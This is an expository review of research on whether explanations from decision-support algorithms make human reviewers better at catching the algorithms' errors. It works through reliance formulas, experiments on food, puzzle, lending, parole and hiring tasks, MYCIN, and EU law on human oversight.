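# Does showing an algorithm's reasoning make its reviewers more or less critical of its conclusions?

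## What reviewers decide and how deference is measured

A decision-support tool proposes a conclusion on a case and leaves the final decision to a person. Banks use such tools on loan applications, hospitals on scans, and employers on job applications. The reviewer is the person who sees the proposed conclusion and accepts or overrides it. The usual argument for having a reviewer is that the algorithm will sometimes be wrong and someone should be there to notice. Errors are hard to notice when the tool shows only its conclusion, so designers often add an explanation, meaning any material that accompanies a conclusion and gives grounds for it. Lawmakers sometimes require one.

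Researchers disagree about how seeing an algorithm's reasoning affects reviewers. Some think it gives reviewers something to criticise. Others think it persuades them, even when the algorithm is wrong. Still others think the effect depends on how much time and effort a reviewer needs to test a conclusion or the reasons for it.

A recruiter might use a tool to screen applications for a warehouse supervisor job. For one applicant, the tool displays only the word "reject". The recruiter can accept that recommendation, or override it and invite the applicant to an interview. Without any reasoning to review, the recruiter has to assess the application independently, rely on the tool's past record, or guess.

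The tool could display several kinds of explanation beside its recommendation. It could highlight the features of the application that weighed most in the calculation, such as an eighteen-month gap in employment and a missing forklift certificate. It could show similar cases, such as four earlier applicants whom the algorithm groups with this one, and their outcomes. It could display sub-conclusions, the intermediate judgments from which the algorithm builds its final one, such as 2 out of 5 for experience and 4 out of 5 for qualifications. A language model could write a narrative explanation that justifies the recommendation in fluent prose. If a language model made the recommendation, the tool could also display the model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it produces before its answer.

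These displays differ in how easily the recruiter can check them. Looking up a certificate takes ten seconds. A score of 2 for experience is harder to dispute because the screen doesn't show what would have earned a 3. A paragraph of prose can read well but have little to do with the calculation behind the "reject", which researchers call a lack of faithfulness.

### Four outcomes and a formula

The conclusion is right or wrong, and the reviewer follows it or overrides it, which makes four possible outcomes. Following a wrong conclusion is overreliance. Overriding a right one is underreliance. An override of a wrong conclusion is corrective, and it is the only outcome in which the reviewer improves on the tool. (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment on used-car prices, use the terms correct and detrimental adherence, corrective and detrimental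 overriding.)

Where there are only two possible decisions, three numbers determine how often a tool and its reviewers get the case right. Let *p* be the algorithm's accuracy, *a* the rate at which reviewers follow it when it is right, and *b* the rate at which they follow it when it is wrong. Then

accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *b*)

The term *p*·*a* counts the right conclusions that reviewers kept, and (1 − *p*)·(1 − *b*) the wrong ones that they threw out.

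Suppose the recruiter's tool is right in 75% of cases, and recruiters follow it 70% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Their accuracy is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 62.5%. If a new display only makes them more likely to follow the tool, raising both rates by ten points, their accuracy rises to 67.5%.

| Per 100 cases | *a* = 0.70, *b* = 0.60 | *a* = 0.80, *b* = 0.70 |
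|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion, followed | 52.5 | 60 |
| Right conclusion, overridden (underreliance) | 22.5 | 15 |
| Wrong conclusion, followed (overreliance) | 15 | 17.5 |
| Wrong conclusion, overridden (corrective) | 10 | 7.5 |
| Correct final decisions | 62.5 | 67.5 |

With the display, recruiters catch 7.5 of the tool's 25 errors, down from 10 without it. The gain in the bottom row comes entirely from recruiters overriding fewer of the tool's correct conclusions. A designer who looked only at that row would call the display a success and miss the drop in errors caught.

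In general, raising both rates by an amount *d* changes accuracy by (2*p* − 1)·*d*, which is positive for any tool that is right more than half the time and grows as the tool improves. At *p* = 0.95, the same ten-point rise adds 9 points of accuracy, from 68.5% to 77.5%, while the errors caught fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 cases. The better the algorithm, the better a display that merely makes people agree will look in an experiment that reports only accuracy.

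Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, though in most settings some are worse than others. If a missed error is five times as harmful as a wrong override, the agreeable display does more harm than good, because the 2.5 extra missed errors add 12.5 units of harm and the 7.5 wrong overrides that recruiters no longer make remove only 7.5. The two effects balance when a missed error is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as harmful as a wrong override, where *p* is the tool's accuracy. That ratio is three to one for this tool and nineteen to one for a tool that is right 95% of the time.

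If these recruiters accepted every recommendation, they would be right 75% of the time, which is more accurate than either column of the table. Review improves on the tool's accuracy only when corrective overrides outnumber wrong ones, and the original recruiters make 22.5 wrong overrides and 10 corrective ones per 100 cases. The ranking reverses when accepting a wrong recommendation counts five times as much as overriding a correct one. Weighted errors per 100 cases then total 125 for accepting everything, 102.5 for the more agreeable recruiters, and 97.5 for the original ones.

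### Two questions inside "more critical"

A higher *a* together with a lower *b* helps, however serious each kind of error is. Achieving both takes discrimination, the ability to tell the algorithm's right conclusions from its wrong ones. The simplest measure of discrimination is the gap *a* − *b*, which is ten points in both columns of the table. Deference is how often reviewers follow the algorithm, whether it is right or wrong, and it rises from 67.5% to 77.5%.

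Asking whether explanations make reviewers more critical means asking both whether reviewers override more often and whether they override the right cases. An explanation could make reviewers more suspicious without making them better at telling right conclusions from wrong ones. The recruiter example shows this when read in reverse, with recruiters catching more errors but overturning even more correct conclusions. Total accuracy cannot distinguish the two effects because, as Mishra and colleagues point out, the same gain can come from adopting right advice more often or from getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

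Many researchers take appropriate reliance as the ideal. Under the common definition cited by *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), reviewers achieve it when they agree with the algorithm whenever it is right and disagree whenever it is wrong (*a* = 1 and *b* = 0 in the notation above). No reviewer achieves this, and one who knows nothing about the case beyond the tool's conclusion cannot even get closer to it. The way studies report their results makes it hard to see how far reviewers fall short. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance through behaviour. Sixteen reported accuracy, thirteen overreliance and only eight underreliance, so at least five reported overreliance without underreliance.

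Overreliance is also distinct from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Automation bias is one possible cause of overreliance, which is an outcome that an experimenter can count. A recruiter may also follow a wrong "reject" after reading the application carefully and making the same mistake as the algorithm, or after reasonably deciding that a minor case is not worth twenty minutes of checking when the tool has a good record.

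### Why ratings of trust are poor evidence

Counting outcomes requires cases with known answers, some of which the tool gets wrong. Researchers can much more easily ask people whether they trust the tool and which display they prefer. Another easy method is the proxy task, in which participants look at an explanation and predict what the algorithm will decide, without making the decision themselves.

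Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared both methods with real decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates that it had classed with this one or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people, who knew the true fat content, predicted the AI's answer. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the plates themselves. Of these, 65 saw both kinds of explanation in turn, and the rest had recommendations without explanations or no AI.

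People making real decisions trusted the ingredient lists more than the similar cases (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 63% preferred the AI that offered the lists. When the AI was right, people answered correctly 81% of the time with ingredient lists and 78% with similar cases, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% with similar cases. *b* was therefore higher with the display people preferred, 0.52 against 0.37. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays, so it would not have revealed this difference either.

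The preference was reversed in the proxy task, where 62% preferred the AI that showed similar cases. People also tended to trust that AI more, though they performed equally well with both, at 64%. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People predicting the AI's answer have to study the explanation, so they favour the kind that takes less work, whereas people making a decision can glance at a list of ingredients, decide it looks competent and move on. Asking people to think aloud also seems to change their preference. Of eleven volunteers who did so during the real task, eight preferred similar cases, as the proxy group had. Sixty-five people is a small sample for this comparison, but the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

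Trust ratings can also mislead when researchers pool people who saw different versions of the screen. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who reported more trust followed the AI's recommendations more often across the whole sample (a correlation of 0.425). Within each of the three explanation conditions, however, those who reported more trust tended to follow the recommendations less often, though clearly so in only two.

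### Answering before the advice appears

In most of these experiments, reviewers record their own answer, then see the algorithm's, then decide whether to change theirs. The recruiter probably doesn't work this way. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used this order at least once, and four had a version that showed the advice from the start.

The extra step is needed because a reviewer can agree with a tool without being influenced by it. If the recruiter would have rejected the applicant anyway, the tool's "reject" changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer already matches the advice. Two measures therefore use only the disagreements. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which reviewers switch when they began wrong and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which reviewers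 keep their answer when they began right and the tool was wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) adds the switch fraction, the share of all initial disagreements that end with the person adopting the system's answer, right or wrong.

The difference can be large. In the worked example the tool makes 25 errors per 100 cases and recruiters follow 15 of them, a failure rate of 60%. Suppose that in nine of those 15 cases the recruiter's first answer was already the same mistake. In the remaining 16 of the 25 cases, the recruiter began with the right answer, kept it in ten and switched to the tool's wrong answer in six. Relative self-reliance is then 62.5%, and the tool's advice changed the outcome in six cases rather than 15. The other nine applicants were also wrongly rejected, but an explanation that made recruiters trust the tool less would do little to prevent those errors.

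Reviewers' first, unaided predictions also provide a benchmark. With them, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) can compare people's actual performance with that of the reviewer alone, the algorithm alone, and the best possible combination of their information.

But answering first changes how reviewers treat the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen that compared several arrangements and found that people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the system's recommendation. Someone who has already chosen "invite" has a reason to look hard at a "reject", which a reviewer lacks when a workplace tool shows its recommendation first. The rates at which people follow recommendations in the two set-ups are therefore not interchangeable, and answer-first experiments probably understate how much people defer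 to tools that show the recommendation first.

### How much people defer without an explanation

Any effect of explanations is a change from some starting point, and the starting point varies a great deal.

The five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), with 3,132 participants, are at one extreme. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and picked details that the language model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, 36% of responses were some form of "I don't know" without AI, compared with 6% when people could consult it. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Thedrop was similar, from 35% to 1%, when the advice appeared on the screen without people asking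 for it. Across the experiments without money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a hundred-point scale.

The accuracy formula leaves out the option of admitting uncertainty, which people used less when they had advice. A recruiter who is unsure can often ask a colleague or telephone the applicant, but a ready answer on the screen seems to make people less inclined to admit that they are unsure. Paying ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten for each wrong one restored some of this caution, though in the version with automatic advice the rate of admitted uncertainty rose only from 1% to 7%. Because the AI was almost never right, these experiments can't show how well people separate good advice from bad. They do show that people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right,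 since accuracy fell well below what participants managed alone.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied whether the advice was right, so their results show how often people followed both right and wrong advice. Participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting one, at random. In the first study, with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The chatbot gave a short rationale with each answer, so this is not strictly a baseline without explanations.

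Not all of that 79.8% is deference. People working without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, so many of those who followed a wrong answer might well have made the same mistake unaided. Comparing accuracy between groups is a safer way to measure deference. Accuracy was 31.5% when the chatbot had the wrong answer ready and 71.0% when it had the right one. General trust in AI, measured by a short questionnaire, predicted who would follow the wrong answers. Trust ratings can therefore help predict which people will defer, even if they are a bad guide to the effects of different displays.

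In a later study with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. With these incentives and feedback, overrides of wrong answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and following of right answers rose from 87.6% to 92.2%. The gap between *a* and *b* grew from under 8 points to more than 34, which is discrimination in the strict sense rather than a general increase in suspicion. The puzzles have more than two possible answers, so a person can reject a wrong answer and then give another wrong one. Across all the studies, this happened on 7.1% of the trials where people consulted a chatbot that was wrong. Only about three in four overrides produced the correct answer, so outside two-option tasks, the simple formula's term for corrective overrides must also be multiplied by the share that are correct.

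People can also err in the other direction. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 1,501 members of the public judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. With each statement, participants saw a link to a web search and a language model's estimate of the probability that the statement was true, with no reasons given. They classified 73.5% of statements correctly, compared with the 73.3% they would have got by always going along with the AI.

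That near-tie combines two opposite results. When the AI's estimate was near 50%, people did clearly better than it did, and at 50% they were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, they did worse than they would have by following it. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it put the chance of truth at 95%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to defer mostly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves, and hardly at all to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants marked as certainly false, 29% were true. Participants deferred too little to a confident AI even though they also put in less effort when it was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%.

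Researchers call trusting a machine less than its record warrants algorithm aversion, and trusting it too much algorithm appreciation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found each. The difference between the puzzle-solvers and the fact-checkers could have several causes. The fact-checkers saw a number, while the puzzle-solvers saw an answer in words. The fact-checkers also had easy access to a search engine, had money at stake on each statement, and saw the correct answer after every judgment. None of these experiments isolates which of those differences mattered most. The effect of a more persuasive display depends on the starting point. On the statements about which the AI was confident, following it more would have raised accuracy. With a chatbot that is wrong half the time, *p* is 0.5, and a uniform rise in deference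 would barely change accuracy, but reviewers would accept more of the chatbot's errors.

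## The view that visible reasoning makes reviewers more critical

A recruiter who sees only "reject" has no stated reasons to check. If the tool also cites an eighteen-month gap in employment and a missing forklift certificate, the recruiter can check both. The certificate may be on page two of the application, or the applicant may have spent the gap on a full-time logistics course, which would be little reason to expect a bad supervisor. Either discovery would show where the calculation went wrong and give the recruiter grounds for an override that a manager would accept.

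The case for showing reviewers an algorithm's reasoning rests largely on the fact that a premise is easier to judge than a conclusion. A recruiter can check "no forklift certificate" by looking at the application, but has to repeat the whole assessment to judge "reject" properly. A list of reasons also shows what the algorithm left out. If the recruiter knows that the applicant kept a warehouse running through a flood, they can see that the algorithm didn't consider anything like that.

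Suppose again that the tool is right in 75 of 100 cases. The displayed grounds contain a mistake that the recruiter can find in 10 of the 25 wrong cases and 3 of the 75 right ones. A recruiter who overrides the tool only in those 13 cases corrects 10 errors and overturns 3 right conclusions, which leaves 82 correct decisions, compared with 75 for the tool alone. The recruiters in the earlier example also corrected 10 errors, but they overturned 22.5 right conclusions.

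In general, let *h* be the share of wrong conclusions whose grounds contain a visible flaw, and *f* the share of right conclusions whose grounds do. For a reviewer who otherwise accepts everything, overriding the flawed cases raises accuracy when

(1 − *p*)·*h* > *p*·*f*

or, put differently, when *h*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). Visible flaws must be more than three times as common among the wrong conclusions as among the right ones if the tool is right 75% of the time, and more than nineteen times as common if it is right 95% of the time. (In the example they are ten times as common.) The argument therefore needs more than reviewers who can spot a bad reason. Bad reasons also have to go with bad conclusions, and the better the algorithm, the more closely they have to do so.

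Advocates have rarely stated that condition. Jonathan Dodge and colleagues wrote in 2019 that explanations enable people "to identify and address fairness and other issues". Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) quote this line in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* as typical of the hopes they set out to test.

### Rules that a physician could question

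The idea is older than modern machine learning. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections and the antibiotics to treat them. MYCIN was an expert system, which means it drew its conclusions from rules that specialists had helped to write. It had several hundred rules, each with a number for the strength of the inference. Under one rule, if an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence that it is *Bacteroides*, with a strength of 0.6 out of a maximum of 1.

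MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could settle the identity, then the facts those rules needed, and it displayed a question whenever a fact was missing. These steps formed a chain from the final goal down to single facts, and the physician could move along it with two commands. WHY went up the chain to show the purpose of the current question, and HOW went down it to show the origin of a conclusion.

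Suppose the program displays a question about whether the organism grows without oxygen, and the physician types WHY. The program then explains that the answer will help identify the organism. The stain is already recorded as Gram-negative and the shape as a rod, so if the organism also grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. Typing WHY again shows the higher goal, finding out which organisms need treatment. Typing HOW with the number of a listed fact shows its source, either another rule or something the physician entered earlier. A physician who remembers that laboratory staff doubted the stain result can then see which step to distrust.

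No later system fits the argument much better than MYCIN. Each line of its reply to WHY was a rule or fact that the program had used, so the display was faithful to the calculation, which is often untrue of the explanations that language models write. But WHY did not give the reasons behind the rules. William Clancey, who built a teaching program on top of MYCIN, pointed out in 1983 that MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children but no record of the reason, which is that the drug stains developing teeth. A physician with a dangerously ill child and no other effective drug would want to know that, because treating the child may matter more than avoiding stained teeth. The display showed the physician the rule but gave no way to decide whether it held in this case.

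In 1981 Randy Teach and Shortliffe published a survey in which physicians rated possible capabilities of computer consultation programs. The physicians rated the ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions highest, well above never making a mistake. Designers have cited the survey ever since as a reason to build in explanations. But it recorded what physicians said they wanted, and the food experiments of Buçinca and colleagues showed that people's preferences among displays are a poor guide to how well they decide with them. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so nobody found out from practice whether WHY and HOW led physicians to catch its errors. Later experiments with expert systems mostly examined whether explanations made users accept the advice, which is close to the opposite of helping them catch errors.

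### How explanation became a legal requirement

European data protection law took up the idea. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but an organisation that relies on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle people to meaningful information about the logic involved.

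In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found that 20 of them restrict or regulate "solely" automated decisions. Green notes that if "solely" is read literally, an organisation can escape these rules by having an employee approve whatever the algorithm proposes.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan based on information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision and that it had only supplied information. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender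 "draws strongly" on it, and the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A bank employee who nearly always follows the score therefore doesn't take the case outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The ruling gives organisations a legal reason to want reviewers who can disagree with an algorithm, and giving those reviewers an explanation seems the obvious way to help them do so.

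The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more explicit. Under Article 13, companies that build high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. Under Article 14, the builders must also design the systems so that their human overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 86 entitles a person affected by a decision to a clear and meaningful explanation, from the organisation using the system, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. South Korea's AI law has similar requirements for "high-impact" systems, as Global HR Community's *AI Explainability* notes.

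All three articles were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. It postpones Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission did not postpone Article 86, but the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for those systems have yet to take effect.

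Articles 13 and 14 rest on the assumption that someone who can interpret an output is better able to override it when it is wrong. Nobody has to show that this is true of a particular display, so a provider can comply by supplying an explanation that makes reviewers no better at catching errors, or even makes them worse at it.

### Objections from a regulator and a legal scholar

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has questioned that assumption. Its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), lists the belief that transparency and explainable AI improve oversight as one of several flawed assumptions. The paper argues that explanation tools mostly clarify how a system handles routine cases, while a reviewer matters most in the unusual ones. A coherent explanation of an unusual case can then create false confidence.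 In the inequality above, *h* is small because the grounds for the wrong conclusions look much like the grounds for the right ones.

The EDPS illustrates this with a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. But the regulator's position is milder than the heading suggests. It says the assumption "can sometimes be misleading", and elsewhere in the paper it recommends that systems offer a clear rationale so that operators can evaluate whether the logic is sound. It objects to organisations counting on explanations to make oversight work.

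Of the 41 documents Green discusses, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Those seven suggest that meaningful input requires reviewers who are free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider other information. Several recommend explanations to help reviewers understand the algorithm. Green responds by citing experiments in which explanations didn't help people use predictions, or led them to trust wrong ones. Another argument, which goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation, is that organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green thinks judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one.

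A defender of explanations can reasonably reply that checking a premise is a different task from making a prediction. A recruiter who is bad at forecasting job performance can still find a certificate. Green's structural argument is therefore more convincing when the display offers only scores and weights than when it gives reasons based on facts that somebody can look up.

The reply doesn't address Green's political objection that oversight rules make flawed algorithms look safe to adopt and shift blame onto front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had put the system's error rate at 96%. Explanations could make this worse, because a reviewer who was shown the algorithm's reasons can't plead ignorance. Green wants agencies to publish evidence that their form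 of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Under such a rule, agencies would have to test the value of each explanation display.

### When the reason is one that people object to

The best evidence that visible reasoning provokes criticism comes from lending. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, and their choices could decide what happened to real $10,000 loans. An AI had classed one unemployed borrower as low risk and another as high risk. Participants could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or treat both alike. The study's advance registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), describes a plan for 2,500 participants and three versions of the explanation. One was a vague account of how a neural network predicts risk, another added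 the financial factors behind the high-risk label, and the last included the borrower's race and gender among those factors.

Participants overrode the AI more often when the explanation showed that it had penalised a borrower for being non-White or female. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study, gives the increase as 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Participants' estimates of how well the borrowers would repay did not explain the increase. Participants seem to have still believed the AI's prediction but refused to act on it.

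Chan's participants behaved much as the argument predicts. They found an objectionable premise and rejected the conclusion that depended on it, which they would have had no reason to do if they had seen only a risk score. But their overrides didn't correct an inaccurate prediction, since the AI's recommendation was still the one that maximised profit. The result shows that an explanation can make people more critical on moral grounds, but not that they became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Roughly three-quarters of participants did not switch to equal treatment even though they could see the penalty.

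In the main experiment of the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others received a dollar if the loan was repaid. The second group chose to see the prediction more often but was 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details (odd and even telephone numbers, in the registered design) replaced the demographic ones. Participants with money at stake seem to have avoided finding out that the profitable choice was also discriminatory.

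Banks and employers reward their staff in much the same way, so Chan's result is a reason for caution about optional explanations in particular. The EDPS describes a European study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, with findings consistent with Chan's. The professionals were no more likely to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

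Chan's second experiment is closer to the recruiter's problem. Participants had to predict whether a borrower would repay a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment. They stated how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the cause. They were then told for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because it would now show whether the AI had misread the gap or had based the label on something else, in which case the label might still be sound. Yet the amount they offered fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% only when Chan took them through the logic step by step.

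In this task the explanation could do what its advocates hope for, because combining it with the private information improved accuracy. But participants did not realize that the two were useful in combination. A recruiter who knows about the logistics course might likewise feel that there is nothing more to learn, and never check whether the gap caused the "reject".

### A parole experiment with a weaker result than its title

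Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried telling people directly about an AI's bias. Forty-eight Americans, with equal numbers of Black and White men and women, decided whether to grant parole to a series of candidates. The researchers took the candidates' criminal histories from real arrest records in Florida and reassigned race and sex so that no group had worse histories than another. Each participant made decisions in three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed bias between ethnic groups. The researchers generated the charts from random numbers, and the recommendations were right exactly half the time.

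The team measured bias as the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy for Black and for White candidates. The average gap was 26.6 points when participants worked alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts. The gap between male and female candidates shrank similarly, from 24.5 to 17.2 to 11.0. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer than they were alone, and marginally fairer than with recommendations only.

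However, the number of decisions also changed between the conditions, from 8 to 16 to 32, and a small sample can produce a gap even in someone with no bias. By luck alone, a participant who is right 60% of the time for both groups would show an average gap of about 27 points with four candidates from each group, 19 with eight, and 14 with sixteen. The reported gaps are close to these figures and, if anything, slightly smaller. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand that led them to think the unequal numbers would not matter, but the reported gaps are too close to those expected by chance to credit the charts with the improvement.

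They also report that decisions to deny parole became more accurate, from 45% correct when participants worked alone to 63% with the charts. The 45% is odd because half of the candidates had reoffended and participants were right about 60% of candidates overall, so more than half of all denials must have been correct. The low average probably comes from participants who denied parole to very few of their eight candidates, which made their individual percentages extreme.

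Overall accuracy barely moved, at 60.2%, 59.4% and 59.8%. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the AI was right half the time, these averages imply that participants followed right recommendations (*a*) 68% of the time without the charts and 66% with them, and wrong ones (*b*) 49% and 47% of the time. If the charts affected deference at all, they reduced it slightly and about equally for right and wrong recommendations, leaving discrimination unchanged.

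The study's design made any other result unlikely, because a chart of an AI's overall bias has no bearing on whether its recommendation about a particular candidate is right, and the bias in this study was invented. Participants also found the tool harder to use with the charts, rating its usability at 65 out of 100, compared with 73 without them. An accurate chart of a real bias might have more effect, for instance by showing reviewers which group's "deny" recommendations they should doubt.

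### The same recommendations with different reasons

The experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues is a more direct test, because it varied the AI's reasons while keeping its conclusions fixed. Six hundred people read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each belonged to a professor or a teacher, earning five pence for each right answer. An AI recommended an answer for each biography. It was right about eight of them, and its six mistakes all followed gender stereotypes. It labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

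One group saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw highlighted words, which came from two different models that agreed on all 14 cases. One model used job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife". Both models were simple enough for the highlighting to show accurately which words they used. The gendered version is close to an ideal case for the argument, because hardly anyone thinks the word "she" is a good reason to call someone a teacher.

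On a five-point scale, people rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 when they saw gendered words and 3.53 when they saw job-related ones. They also overrode the AI more often when they saw gendered words, by 4.5 percentage points, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds*. Across both groups with explanations, people who thought the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who thought it most fair.

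But the additional overrides did not improve accuracy, which was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words. These differences could be due to chance. As people's opinion of the AI's fairness fell, they overrode more of its wrong recommendations and more of its right ones at about the same rate. The inequality explains this result, because the gendered words were there whether the recommendation was right or wrong, so *h* and *f* were nearly equal. Participants had a good reason to distrust the model but could not tell which of its 14 answers to change.

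Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Gendered highlighting cut this gap to 9.7 points and also narrowed the gap for teachers mistaken for professors. If fairness means equal error rates, that is a considerable improvement. The gap for professors narrowed because participants made fewer mistakes about the women and more about the men. Schoeffer and colleagues are right to distinguish equalising error rates from catching the AI's errors, though the change may still help women whom recruiters would otherwise overlook.

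Job-related words had the reverse effect. Both gaps widened, and people corrected fewer of the mistakes about male teachers than they did with no explanation. The two models made the same recommendations and the same errors, but reviewers were less critical of the one whose reasons looked respectable. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes reviewers will use explanations to find bias, because models can discriminate through proxies that look sensible to most reviewers, such as a person's university or the length of their credit history.

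Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes a field study at Tapestry, the company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, in which staff overruled a simple rule more often than a machine-learning model. The staff decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Half of their recommendations came from the rule, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, and half came from the model, which used sixteen weeks of sales together with promotions and holidays. Staff could see how the rule worked, made up stories about where it had gone wrong, and acted on them. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, this left shops with more empty shelves and lower revenue.

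The comparison is confounded because staff knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop the machine-learning model, which the researchers think also made them more willing to accept its advice. Still, the interviews suggest the same overconfidence that Agarwal and colleagues found in their fact-checkers. When Tapestry's staff could follow a calculation, they found many reasons to disagree with it, but too few were good reasons.

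### Explanations for people other than the reviewer

Defenders of explanation can concede most of this and still want the law to require explanations, because reviewers are not the only people who might read them. Buijsman (2026) takes this position in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, arguing that an explanation can be worth having even if it does not make decisions more accurate. Someone may need it to audit the system, to appeal, or to understand what has happened to them.

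Members of the public give similar reasons. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) valued explanations for detecting errors (such as wrong data behind a poor credit score), preparing appeals, and exposing discrimination in the screening of job applicants. They also wanted to know what to do differently next time. Some thought doctors might learn medicine from a system that explained its reasoning.

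The person affected is often a better critic than the reviewer. The rejected applicant knows, without looking anything up, that she holds a forklift certificate and what she was doing during those eighteen months. She also has a strong reason to read the explanation carefully, whereas Chan's loan officers had a financial reason not to open it. The Court of Justice strengthened her position in February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company whose assessment had led to a customer being refused a mobile-phone contract. The Court held that people can demand an intelligible account of how an automated assessment used their data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

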